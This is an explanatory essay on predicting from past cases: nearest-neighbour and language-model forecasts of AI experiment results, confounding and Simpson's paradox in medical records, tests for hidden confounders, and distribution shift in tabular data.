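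*Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1992), which presents an earlier version of the theory, notes that any two actions draw their values from completely separate sets of past cases, and this helps to explain the mistake. In this file, the 37 comes from 40 robust patients and 10 frail ones, while the 21 comes from 10 robust and 40 frail, so frailty confounds the comparison.

For predicting an outcome instead of choosing an action, Gayer and Gilboa (2012), in *Analogies and Theories*, use a similar sum. Each possible outcome y gets

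score(y) = Σ βᵗ⁻ⁱ × s(xᵢ, xₜ),

summed over the past cases i that had that outcome. Here xᵢ and xₜ are the recorded features of the past case and the target case, and β is a number no greater than 1 that can give older cases less weight. If β is 1 and all cases count as equally similar, the scores are proportional to the past frequencies, which brings back the straight rule.

*Nearest-neighbour prediction* is a simple algorithm of this type. It finds the k past cases whose features are most similar to the target's, gives each a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, and predicts the average or median outcome of those k cases.

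Neither method can take account of a factor missing from the records, because the function s compares only xᵢ and xₜ. Suppose two new patients have identical records, but one is robust and the other frail. Each past case is then equally similar to both, so both patients get the same prediction. With the drug, the robust patient's chance of recovery is 80% and the frail patient's is 50%, so any single figure is at least 15 points off for one of them. The old clinic's file gives 74%, which is 24 points too high for the frail patient.

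Changing k doesn't help, and neither does learning the similarity function from the data. The prediction can improve only if some recorded column carries information about frailty, as age might.

Gayer and Gilboa also studied when a reasoner who can use both general theories and similar cases will come to rely on one or the other. They prove that, under mild conditions, the reasoner will come to rely on theories if some computer program can generate every outcome from what the reasoner has observed. If no program can, the reasoner may come to rely mainly on similar cases. In their weather example, good models exist for tomorrow's weather, but a forecast for a day next year is usually little more than an average of past years.

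### Neighbours and a language model on 2,653 experiments

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest neighbours with a language model on real past cases. Both had to predict what a change to an AI system would do before anybody tried it. The 2,653 recorded experiments covered nine research settings and took 171,862 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. In six settings, the experimenters trained small language models from scratch. In the other three, they trained an existing model further on mathematics or programming, or made a finished model run faster.

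Each record describes the setting, the change and the result. The setting includes its *reference recipe*, the unmodified set-up that every change starts from, and the result is the gain or loss relative to that recipe. When the experimenters trained models from scratch, they measured results in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a test text. A positive gain means fewer bits.

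Wang and colleagues gave the language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a description of the setting and of the proposed change. In some conditions they also put past records in its prompt, without retraining it. They scored predictions mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the real order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

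In the five settings where the past and target cases came from the same environment, the language model's mean rank correlation rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. The neighbour method averaged about 0.56 and did better than the language model without records in four of the five, so looking up similar changes works tolerably well within one environment.

Wang and colleagues then tested transfer to a setting with no records of its own. They did this for five of the settings where models are trained from scratch, taking each in turn as the target. The predictors had 244 records from the other four and had to predict the results of 71 changes. The rank correlations were:

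| Target setting | Nearest neighbours | Language model, no records | Language model, records from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Marin | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Nanochat | −0.17 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The neighbour method now did worse than the language model without records on every target, and on Nanochat its ranking was slightly worse than no ranking at all. The comparison puts the method at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the 71 changes from the records, while in practice a researcher could often find almost the same change in another setting. But the language model with records used the same reduced set.

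Records from other settings did not help everywhere. On OLMo3-190M and Marin, the 95% intervals for the improvement in rank correlation include zero. On OLMo3-190M, the language model's average error rose slightly when it had the records, from 0.0079 to 0.0086 bits per byte, even though they included experiments on a smaller version of the same model. Averaged over the five targets, the error fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122. Some error is unavoidable, since rerunning an unchanged recipe with a different random seed typically moves the score by 0.003 to 0.006.

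Better rankings matter mainly because researchers can run only a few experiments. When each method picked three of sixteen changes, records from other settings cut the language model's mean shortfall from the best available change by 52%. On Marin, though, its picks got slightly worse. On Nanochat, the neighbour method's picks fell further short of the best change than random picks did.

Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer search on OLMo3-100M, with eight rounds of three experiments each. Starting with records from the other settings raised the best gain found by 11.6%, compared with 15.8% for records from the same setting. In a further test there with 13 language models, the weakest model with same-setting records ranked changes better (0.64) than the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning didn't make up for missing records. Claude Opus 5 scored at most 0.65 without records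 at any reasoning effort, and 0.89 with records at the lowest effort.

This is good evidence that past cases from one environment can help a language model in another, but the environments are closely related. All five targets are small language models with at most a few hundred million weights, and the same team ran the experiments and scored them on the same ten tasks.

### The optimiser that Nanochat already had

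One of the changes in the Nanochat setting was a variant of Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training). Most of the similar changes in the other settings had brought gains, so the neighbour method predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. The change instead worsened the result by 0.036. The language model, with no records, predicted that it would worsen the result by 0.035.

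Wang and colleagues attribute the neighbours' error to Nanochat's reference recipe, which already used Muon. Switching to Muon from another optimiser may well bring a gain, but a setting that already uses Muon cannot gain from the switch. The optimiser in the recipe is therefore an effect modifier, like frailty in the clinics. In Bartha's terms, it is a critical difference between Nanochat and the settings the neighbours came from.

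Unlike frailty, this difference was in the records. The language model read it in the description of the setting. The neighbour method had the same information, but its measure of similarity seems to have depended mostly on the changes themselves and not on what they would replace. A programmer who knew that the optimiser mattered could have made the method favour neighbours with the same optimiser.

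The example shows a language model using a recorded factor that a cruder method neglected, but not that a language model can detect a factor nobody recorded. Testing that would require removing the optimiser from the description and checking whether the model still predicted a loss. Even that test might be inconclusive, because Nanochat is public software and the model may have read about its optimiser during training. The near-perfect figure of −0.035 is partly luck, given how much scores vary between identical runs.

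### Do language models reason by analogy?

The language model's 0.63 without records may come partly from analogies with experiments described in its training text. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how well language models draw analogies. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. A standard test uses strings of letters: if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because they replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet.

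In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early large language model, could solve such problems and three other kinds of analogy without practice examples. Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be repeating patterns from its training text. They tested it on less familiar variants, such as ones with larger gaps between the letters, and concluded that the results might not support the original claim.

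Other variants shuffle the alphabet. If the order is x, l, k, w, m, then changing xlk to xlw still replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, so lkw should become lkm. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that language models did worse on these problems than on ones that use the ordinary alphabet.

Webb and colleagues answered in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' weakness was in counting along an unfamiliar alphabet. GPT-4 did poorly on these problems without code, but reached roughly human level when it could write and run code to do the counting. Later that year, Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the tests to alphabets made of symbols. It also checked separately that the models understood the altered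 alphabets, since a model that doesn't know which letter comes next could fail a problem even if it grasped the analogy.

The code result is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 could find the relation but had trouble applying it. It doesn't rule out that models also rely on familiar patterns. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, so the results on both sides may not hold for current models. A letter-string puzzle contains everything that determines its answer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how well a model predicts when the past cases lack a factor that matters.

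## Confounding: when the association in past cases is not the effect

The old clinic's file leaves out frailty. In that file, the recovery rate is 32 points higher with the drug than without it, but the drug's effect at that clinic is only 5 points. The example gives separate recovery rates for robust and frail patients, so we can work out where the other 27 points come from.

### Frailty as a common cause

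A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The old clinic's graph has three arrows:

- frailty → drug
- frailty → recovery
- drug → recovery

The first two arrows run from frailty to both the action and the outcome, which makes frailty a *confounder*. They also connect the drug with recovery by a second route, drug ← frailty → recovery. Pearl calls this a *back-door path* because it starts with an arrow pointing into the action. Because of this path, patients on the drug would recover more often even if the drug did nothing.

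Writing do(drug) amounts to deleting the arrow from frailty to drug and leaving the other two in place. A randomised trial deletes it in practice, since a coin toss takes no notice of frailty. The *back-door adjustment formula* does it by calculation, using ordinary records that include the confounder. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, lists it among the standard ways to get from records to effects:

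P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, z) × P(z),

where the sum runs over the values z of the confounder. An analyst takes the recovery rate of treated patients in each group and averages these rates by each group's share of *all* patients. The recovery rate in the file averages the same numbers by each group's share of the *treated* patients. In the old clinic, 80% of treated patients are robust, compared with 20% of untreated ones and 50% of patients overall.

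| | With the drug | Without the drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the file | 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% | +32 |
| Adjusted for frailty | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% | +5 |

So the other 27 points come from comparing a mostly robust group with a mostly frail one.

The formula gives the effect only if the variables in z block every back-door path and none of them is a consequence of the action. Each group must also contain both treated and untreated patients. If the doctors had never given the drug to a frail patient, the file would contain no cases from which to calculate the 50%.

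### Different effects, same records

Without a column for frailty, nobody can apply the formula. A much larger file wouldn't help, because clinics where the drug has very different effects can produce exactly the same records. In each of these three scenarios, half the patients are robust and half are frail:

| | The old clinic | No confounding | Drug harms everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the drug | 80% of robust, 20% of frail | Half of each, by coin toss | 80% of robust, 20% of frail |
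| Robust: recovery with / without | 80% / 90% | 74% / 42% | 88% / 98% |
| Frail: recovery with / without | 50% / 30% | 74% / 42% | 18% / 28% |
| In the file: recovery with / without | 74% / 42% | 74% / 42% | 74% / 42% |
| Effect of the drug | +5 | +32 | −10 |

Half the patients get the drug in every scenario, so the files differ only by chance. Data from a million more patients would give more precise estimates of the 74% and the 42%, but all three scenarios would still fit. The effect is therefore not *identifiable* from this file, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions don't determine its value. The file rules out only the most extreme effects.

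Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, explain the same limit in terms of potential outcomes. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it. To work out the drug's effect from records, an analyst has to assume that, among patients with the same recorded features, who gets the drug is unrelated to these two outcomes. The records can't confirm this assumption because they never include both outcomes for the same patient.

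The scenario where the drug harms everyone is a case of *Simpson's paradox*. Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones among both the robust and the frail, but more often when all patients are combined. This happens because most treated patients are robust, and robust patients recover far more often than frail ones with or without the drug. In a large randomised trial, treated and untreated patients would have the same mix of robust and frail, so the overall difference would have to lie between the differences for robust and frail patients. The old clinic's real figures are a milder case. Anyone who could see the frailty column would notice a problem, because the overall difference of +32 lies outside the range from −10 to +20.

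### When splitting the records is a mistake

Lindley and Novick's figures, which should be split by sex when they describe patients but not by height when they describe plants, are also a case of Simpson's paradox. A causal graph shows why the two cases differ. A patient's sex comes before the treatment and may influence who gets it, so it can be a confounder. A plant's height is a *mediator*, a variable through which the action has part of its effect (variety → height → yield). A farmer who compares only plants of equal height therefore misses the part of the variety's effect that comes through height.

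Van Geloven and colleagues describe a case from the covid-19 pandemic. Researchers fitted a model of covid deaths to the records of more than 17 million British adults, and current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. But the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same lung disease hides much of the damage smoking does. It may also create a false association, because non-smokers with lung disease are more likely to have another cause for it, such as a genetic one, that also makes covid more dangerous. The researchers had warned against interpreting the model causally, but policy-makers at first took smoking to be protective, and France almost left smokers out of its policy of shielding people at high risk.

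A misleading association can also come from *selection*, when the action and the outcome both affect which cases enter the records. Suppose a coin toss decides which patients get a drug that has no effect, and half of the patients recover with or without it. The clinic follows up everyone on the drug, but half of the untreated patients who recover never come back, so they leave no record. For every 100 untreated patients, the clinic therefore records 25 recoveries and 50 failures, a recovery rate of 33%, compared with 50% for treated patients. There is no confounder, and the 17-point gap is entirely due to the missing patients.

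Adjusting for frailty in the old clinic is correct because frailty is not a mediator. But frailty is also an effect modifier, so the adjusted effect of 5 points applies only to a clinic with the same mix of patients.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had usually treated them in intensive care. That missing factor doesn't fit the definition of a confounder, although the case looks like textbook confounding. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to one of the datasets from the original 1990s project. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and has 46 features for each, including asthma, heart rate and chest X-ray findings, but not whether the patient went into intensive care.

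Researchers found the asthma error in the 1990s through a program that learned rules they could read. The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients. They could have corrected this error, but they couldn't read the networks to check for similar ones.

The new model was a sum of separate curves, one for each feature and for some pairs of features, so a doctor could inspect each one. It too learned that asthma lowers the risk. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

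Intensive care is a mediator here (asthma → intensive care → survival), not a confounder of asthma and death, because it doesn't cause asthma. Part of the lower risk may have been a real effect of having asthma in those hospitals. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer only needs to know what will happen under the usual care.

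Caruana, Lou and colleagues proposed setting the asthma term to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object that this misses the main problem. The model estimates how likely a patient is to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient is to survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients.

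Lasko and colleagues are right about this. The edit removes a known danger, but the data don't show how high the new risk should be. Caruana (2017) mentions that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, and some of that advantage might remain if they were treated at home. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana, Lou and colleagues suspected the same explanation but couldn't confirm it.

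Recording intensive care wouldn't have been enough either, because the dataset describes patients in hospital and the question is about patients at home. The same mismatch is common elsewhere. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built models to predict how patients fare on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

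### Hormone therapy and the heart

Between 1982 and 1992, yearly prescriptions of hormone therapy for menopause in the United States rose from 13.6 million to 31.7 million. The therapy was popular partly because it appeared to benefit the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports a 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies. Women who took oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women who took no hormones, and women who took oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk. The 95% interval for the combined therapy ran from 0.53 to 0.84, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

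The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined therapy or a placebo. In 2002, after about five years, it reported that coronary heart disease occurred at a 29% higher rate in the therapy group (hazard ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63), whereas the observational studies had suggested a risk about a third lower. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that a separate part of the trial, which tested oestrogen alone, found no significant increase in coronary heart disease.

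Confounding is one likely reason for the disagreement. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* points out that women's ideas about youth and femininity strongly influence whether they take hormones, and that those ideas may be correlated with unmeasured factors that affect health. One observational study that adjusted for socioeconomic status came close to the trials' results.

Another explanation is that the observational studies compared women who were already taking hormones with women who weren't. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* says that no trial could make this comparison, because a trial follows women from the day they start. Suppose 1,000 women start the therapy and 1,000 don't, and 100 in each group are prone to heart attacks. Suppose also that the therapy raises the prone women's risk in the first year from 20% to 40% and has no effect afterwards. If women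 who have an attack drop out, a study that begins in the second year will include 60 prone women among 960 users and 80 among 980 non-users. At a risk of 20%, 12 users and 16 non-users will have attacks. The users' rate is 23% lower, although the therapy has only done harm. Adjusting for income or education would not correct this selection bias.

A third possibility is that both results were roughly right for the women studied. Most participants in the trial started hormones long after menopause, and later subgroup analyses suggested that the risk may differ for women who start sooner. On this *timing hypothesis*, time since menopause is an effect modifier. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different advice for a woman of fifty. If the benefit seen in the earlier studies was due to confounding, she has no reason to expect it, but on the timing hypothesis she may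 have some reason to.

### How often database studies match trials

After cases like this, many researchers began designing observational studies around a *target trial*. They write down the trial they would like to run, including who could join and when follow-up would start, then select patient records to imitate it. In RCT-DUPLICATE, a large check of this approach, researchers used American insurance records to imitate 32 real drug trials and compared the results.

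Across all the pairs, the correlation between the database results and the trial results was 0.82. Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?* reports that the correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. Slides from May 2026 in Duke-Margolis' *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* give 0.80 for all trials and 0.94 for the closely imitated ones.

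The lower figure for the other 16 trials isn't a measure of confounding, because some of them included steps that don't happen in ordinary care, such as taking participants off a drug that was working for them. Others started treatment in hospital, where insurance records are incomplete. In such cases the trial and the database study may both be right about different questions. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* examines these differences as a source of the disagreement, and calls its analysis exploratory.

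The 0.93 figure also needs some caution. The researchers made the split after the main analysis, and they had chosen all 32 trials partly because insurance records had the information needed to imitate them. A correlation also doesn't reveal an error that all the studies share. If every database study's hazard ratio were exactly 20% below its trial's, the correlation between their logarithms, which the slides plot, would still be 1.

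Observational studies and randomised trials seem to agree less well in less selective comparisons. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews that had compared the two for drugs. The typical estimates were close, with a median ratio of observational to trial results of 0.92. But 43.2% of the comparisons showed differences the researchers classed as extreme, and 17.6% showed statistically significant differences in opposite directions. So errors can largely cancel out across many studies while any single study remains unreliable.

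Most studies that imitate a trial have no real trial to check them against. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* found 106 pairs of imitated and real trials to compare, in 49 studies. Its researchers rejected another 541 papers after reading them in full, and 446 of those had imitated a trial that nobody ever ran. RCT-DUPLICATE gives good reason to think that a careful database study can get a drug's effect right when the records contain the important confounders, but it doesn't show whether the records used in those 446 papers contained them.

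### Tests for hidden confounding

Statisticians have tried to detect hidden confounders directly. Several scenarios can produce the same data, so any such test needs either more data or an assumption that rules out some of the scenarios.

Liu and Xie's test compares the effect estimated from a trial with the effect estimated from ordinary records, and indicates confounding if the two differ by more than chance would explain. In the old clinic, a large enough trial would give +5 against +32 in the records, so the test would correctly indicate confounding. But Liu and Xie assume that the true effect is the same in both datasets. Suppose the old clinic's doctors had given out the drug by coin toss, so that their records correctly showed +5, and the only trial took place at the new clinic, where the effect is −7. The test would then indicate confounding where there is none. It can also miss real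 confounding if the trial is too small to show the difference.

Liu and Xie tried the test on a 1980s Tennessee experiment that had assigned pupils at random to small or regular classes. They set aside 200 pupils as the trial and built a biased dataset from the rest. With the location of the school hidden, small classes appeared to raise test scores by 41.39 points in the biased data, against 24.65 in the trial, and the test detected the difference. But they had created the bias by selecting pupils partly on the outcome, their test scores. In urban and suburban schools, for example, they kept everyone from the regular classes but only the higher-scoring half of the pupils from small classes. The example therefore shows that the test can detect an untrustworthy dataset, but not that it can identify what is wrong with it.

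Without a trial, records from many environments can sometimes take its place. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022), by Karlsson and Krijthe, assumes that the parts of the causal system vary independently from one environment to another. For example, a clinic's prescribing habits must be unrelated to how well its patients respond. Under this assumption, if there is no hidden confounder, one patient's treatment does not help predict another patient's outcome once the analyst knows the second patient's treatment and both patients' recorded features.

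A hidden confounder breaks this rule in a hypothetical group of many clinics, half of them like the old one and half like the new one. An untreated patient has a 55% chance of recovery if another patient at the same clinic got the drug, and a 48% chance if the other patient didn't. The chances differ because the other patient's treatment is evidence of how many frail patients the clinic has, and so of whether the first patient is frail. If every clinic has the same share of frail patients, the treatment no longer provides this evidence, and the test can't detect the confounding, however bad it is. The test can also indicate confounding where there is none if doctors prescribe the drug more often at clinics where it works better.

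Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, claim to detect hidden confounders using only one dataset from one environment. Their method fits a formula for the outcome twice, the second time giving more weight to cases with large input values. If the formula has the right form and there is no hidden confounder, the two fits should differ only by chance. A hidden confounder can change the relationship between inputs and outcome so that the formula no longer matches it, and the best fit then depends on which cases get the most weight. Chen and colleagues say that, with unlimited data, the fits agree if and only if there is no hidden confounder.

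In experiments, the method gave no false alarms and detected strong confounding more than 95% of the time. At the weakest level tested, it did about as well as guessing. The experiments took features from real records of twin births but simulated the treatment and the outcome with simple formulas built from squares. The theory assumes that the hidden factor adds a separate amount to the treatment and to the outcome, that the inputs don't follow a bell curve, and that a fixed set of basic functions can express the true relationship.

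Those assumptions don't seem to be enough for the "if and only if". If the formula is flexible enough to match the average outcome for every combination of inputs, including the confounder's contribution, both fits will reproduce those averages and agree however strong the confounding is. The test therefore works only if its formula can fit the true effect but not the distortion from confounding, and we can't tell from a single dataset whether that is the case.

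The old clinic's file is the simplest example, although the theory does not cover its yes-or-no treatment. If "no drug" is coded as 1 and "drug" as 2, the second fit gives each treated patient four times the weight of an untreated one. The formula has to match only two averages, which are 74% and 42% under either weighting, so the two fits agree. The test would therefore report no hidden confounder, just as it would if the drug really added 32 points.

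## Distribution shift: when the hidden factor is more or less common than before

The old clinic's file gives a wrong estimate of the drug's effect, but it still predicts well who will recover there as long as practice stays the same. Even its predictions of recovery are inaccurate at the new clinic, where many more patients are robust.

In machine learning, a *distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution, P_old(X, Y), and the distribution of the target cases, P_new(X, Y), where X is the recorded features and Y is the outcome.

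### Three kinds of shift

One can split the joint distribution of features and outcomes in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

The three standard kinds of shift each change one of these factors. The examples come from Butler and colleagues:

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones, but patients with the same features fare as before.
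- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. A disease is more common at the second hospital but produces the same symptoms.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y | X) changes and, in the strict version, P(X) stays the same. A hospital revises its treatment protocol, so patients with the same features now fare differently.

Many researchers also use the names loosely, for any change in P(X), P(Y) or P(Y | X), whatever else changes. This loose sense describes what happened, but the standard corrections depend on the strict sense, which is an assumption about what stays the same between the old cases and the new ones.

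The covariate-shift assumption holds if the recorded features alone decide which cases enter the new data. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a prediction model for tables, uses this fact to create artificial shifts. It gives each old case a weight b(x) that depends only on its features, so that

P_new(x, y) = b(x) × P_old(x, y) / Z and P_new(x) = b(x) × P_old(x) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the first by the second cancels b(x) and Z and leaves P_old(y | x), the old outcome rate. A clinic that picked its patients from the old clinic's population by recorded age would meet this condition. A clinic whose patients differ in something unrecorded generally would not.

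### One hidden factor, all three shifts

The rise in the share of robust patients, from 50% to 90%, is enough to produce every kind of shift in the loose sense:

| | Old clinic | New clinic | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 50% | 74% | Covariate |
| Overall recovery | 58% | 77% | Label |
| Recovery among the treated | 74% | 79% | Concept |
| Recovery among the untreated | 42% | 72% | Concept |

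The biggest jump is among untreated patients, although nothing about going untreated has changed. At the old clinic only 20% of them were robust, and at the new one 69% are. Among treated patients the robust share rises from 80% to 97%, which leaves less room for the recovery rate to move. In symbols, with z for frailty,

P(recovery | x) = Σ P(recovery | x, z) × P(z | x).

The first factor in the sum is the same at both clinics and the second is not.

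The quantity that stays fixed under label shift also changes. The share of patients who had taken the drug rises from 64% to 76% among those who recovered, and from 31% to 68% among those who didn't. So none of the strict assumptions is true here.

Reddy and colleagues relate this to the causal graph. A change in the hidden factor causes a pure label shift if the factor affects only the outcome and the outcome produces the features. It causes a pure covariate shift if the factor affects only the features and the features produce the outcome. If the factor affects both, a change in it can cause all the shifts at once. In that case, P(X, Y | hidden factor) stays fixed, but nobody can compute it from records that lack the factor.

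They also looked for the shifts in eight real datasets and reported finding every shift in every dataset, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding. That inference is weak, because a new treatment protocol together with a change in the mix of patients would produce the same shifts. Their measure of concept shift is also suspect. It measures how much information the environment provides about a yes-or-no outcome, which can't exceed one bit, but seven of their eight estimates are above that limit.

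### Reweighting the old cases

The standard correction for covariate shift gives each old case the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

so that the old file has the same mix of features as the target. It needs features from the new place but no outcomes, which makes it attractive when the outcomes will take years to arrive. A developer can use the weights to estimate an average or to retrain a model, multiplying each case's error by its weight.

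At the new clinic 74% of patients get the drug, so treated cases from the old file get a weight of 0.74 / 0.50 = 1.48 and untreated cases get 0.26 / 0.50 = 0.52. The forecast for overall recovery is then

0.74 × 74% + 0.26 × 42% = 66%.

The true figure is 77%. Without any correction, the forecast would have been the old 58%, so reweighting closes about 8 points of the 19-point gap. The other 11 or so come from the change in recovery rates among patients with the same recorded features, which reweighting can't correct. Reweighting also doesn't change the prediction for any single patient, which is still 74% with the drug and 42% without it.

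If the old file included frailty and the new clinic recorded it too, the same method would give the correct forecast. Robust cases would get a weight of 1.8 and frail cases 0.2, for a forecast of 77%. The patients, doctors and drug are the same in both calculations, and only the recorded variables differ. Whether a dataset is labelled as concept shift or covariate shift therefore depends partly on which variables someone chose to record.

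Reweighting can also fail when people change how they take measurements. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital. The inputs there look different, so investigators reweight, but accuracy doesn't improve. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the readings. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a similar case as an example of covariate shift, in which developers train a system on coughs recorded in hospitals and people then use it through their phones. But covariate shift requires P(Y | X) to stay the same, and here it may not. If a phone's microphone makes a healthy cough sound like a sick one from the hospital recordings, the same sound no longer indicates the same chance of illness.

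### Why features alone can't reveal concept shift

It would help to know, before relying on the weights, whether the outcome rates have changed. Features from the target cases can't show this by themselves, however many there are. The proof is short. Let q(x) be the share of target cases with features x, and let r(x) be any rule that assigns an outcome rate between 0 and 1 to each x. Consider a world in which

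- a share q(x) × r(x) of the cases have features x and recover, and
- a share q(x) × (1 − r(x)) have features x and don't recover.

These add up to q(x) whatever r is, so every choice of r produces the same distribution of features, including the choice where r equals the old outcome rate and there is no concept shift. A test that uses only features must therefore raise an alarm equally often for every r.

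An assumption that ties features to outcomes can sometimes be tested from the features alone. Suppose the new clinic's doctors assume a pure label shift. The share of treated patients would then have to lie between the old shares, which were 31% among those who didn't recover and 64% among those who did. The doctors observe 74%, which would require a recovery rate of 131%, so they can reject the assumption before seeing any outcomes. They can't test the covariate-shift assumption this way, because any mix of the target features is compatible with the old outcome rates as long as those features all occurred in the old file.

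This limits what a detector of unusual inputs can do. Checking inputs one at a time would find nothing at the new clinic, since none of them is new. A detector that compares whole batches would pick up the rise in the share treated from 50% to 74%, but it would give the same warning if recovery rates had stayed the same and the old predictions were still right.

A batch detector can also raise no alarm when the predictions are badly wrong. Suppose a third clinic has the same mix of patients as the new clinic, but its doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. Half the patients get it, as at the old clinic, so the inputs match exactly. But 77% of treated patients recover, compared with a predicted 74%, and 84% of untreated patients recover, compared with a predicted 42%. The model's prediction for untreated patients is 42 points too low, and comparing the inputs would not reveal the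 error.

When target cases have features that no past case had, neither the old outcome rate nor the weight w(x) exists for them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of concept shift is then ill-defined, and proposes another that analysts can estimate from samples even without full overlap. By the proof above, those samples must include some outcomes from the target.

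### How common each shift is in tables

Much of the research on distribution shift has used photographs, where the covariate-shift assumption is fairly safe. A photograph of a dog usually contains everything a person needs to call it a dog, and people in other countries would call it a dog too. But in a table, two people with the same age, job and schooling can have very different incomes for reasons that no column records.

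*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that concept shift was the most common kind, although machine-learning research has concentrated on covariate shift. According to Reddy and colleagues, the analysis also suggests that recording more variables improves accuracy in the target if it makes the outcome rates more stable.

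That would make sense if missing variables were behind the shift. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) state this explanation as fact in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, but they don't test it against the alternatives. Outcome rates can also differ because the same job pays less in another state. The paper splits losses of accuracy into a part due to changed features and a part due to changed outcome rates, much like the split of the 19 missing points above into 8 and 11. But this split can't separate the effect of a missing column from that of a real difference in pay.

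Gardner, Popović and Schmidt found a different pattern in a second 2023 benchmark, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a home population and a target population. On the target population, the best of the ordinary tree-based models lost between 1.25 points of accuracy (predicting income in another region) and 34.49 (predicting whether pupils at other schools will answer the next question correctly). Larger changes in P(Y) went with larger losses (correlation about 0.7). The losses had no clear relation to concept shift, and an exploratory analysis suggested that covariate shift was the more likely source of the remaining loss.

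The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" loosely to mean any change in P(Y), which concept shift can cause. At the new clinic, overall recovery rises by 19 points, mostly because recovery rates changed among patients with the same features. Accuracy also depends directly on how common the outcome is. Predicting recovery for everyone is right 90% of the time if 90% of patients recover, and 60% of the time if 60% do, whatever their features. So the correlation doesn't rule out missing variables as a cause, though it doesn't support Liu and colleagues either.

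Neither benchmark shows how often shift reduces accuracy in practice, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which good models lost accuracy, and Liu and colleagues studied only five datasets. Still, concept shift seems common enough in tabular data that a developer who reweights without checking for it takes a considerable risk.

### Attempts to close the gap

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including several designed to handle shift, and none eliminated the drop in accuracy. Where the specialized methods reduced the drop, they mostly did so by lowering accuracy on the training distribution rather than raising it on the target distribution. Liu and colleagues tried 60,000 configurations and found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) reports an earlier study in which several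 leading methods failed to improve predictions of death at hospitals outside the training data.

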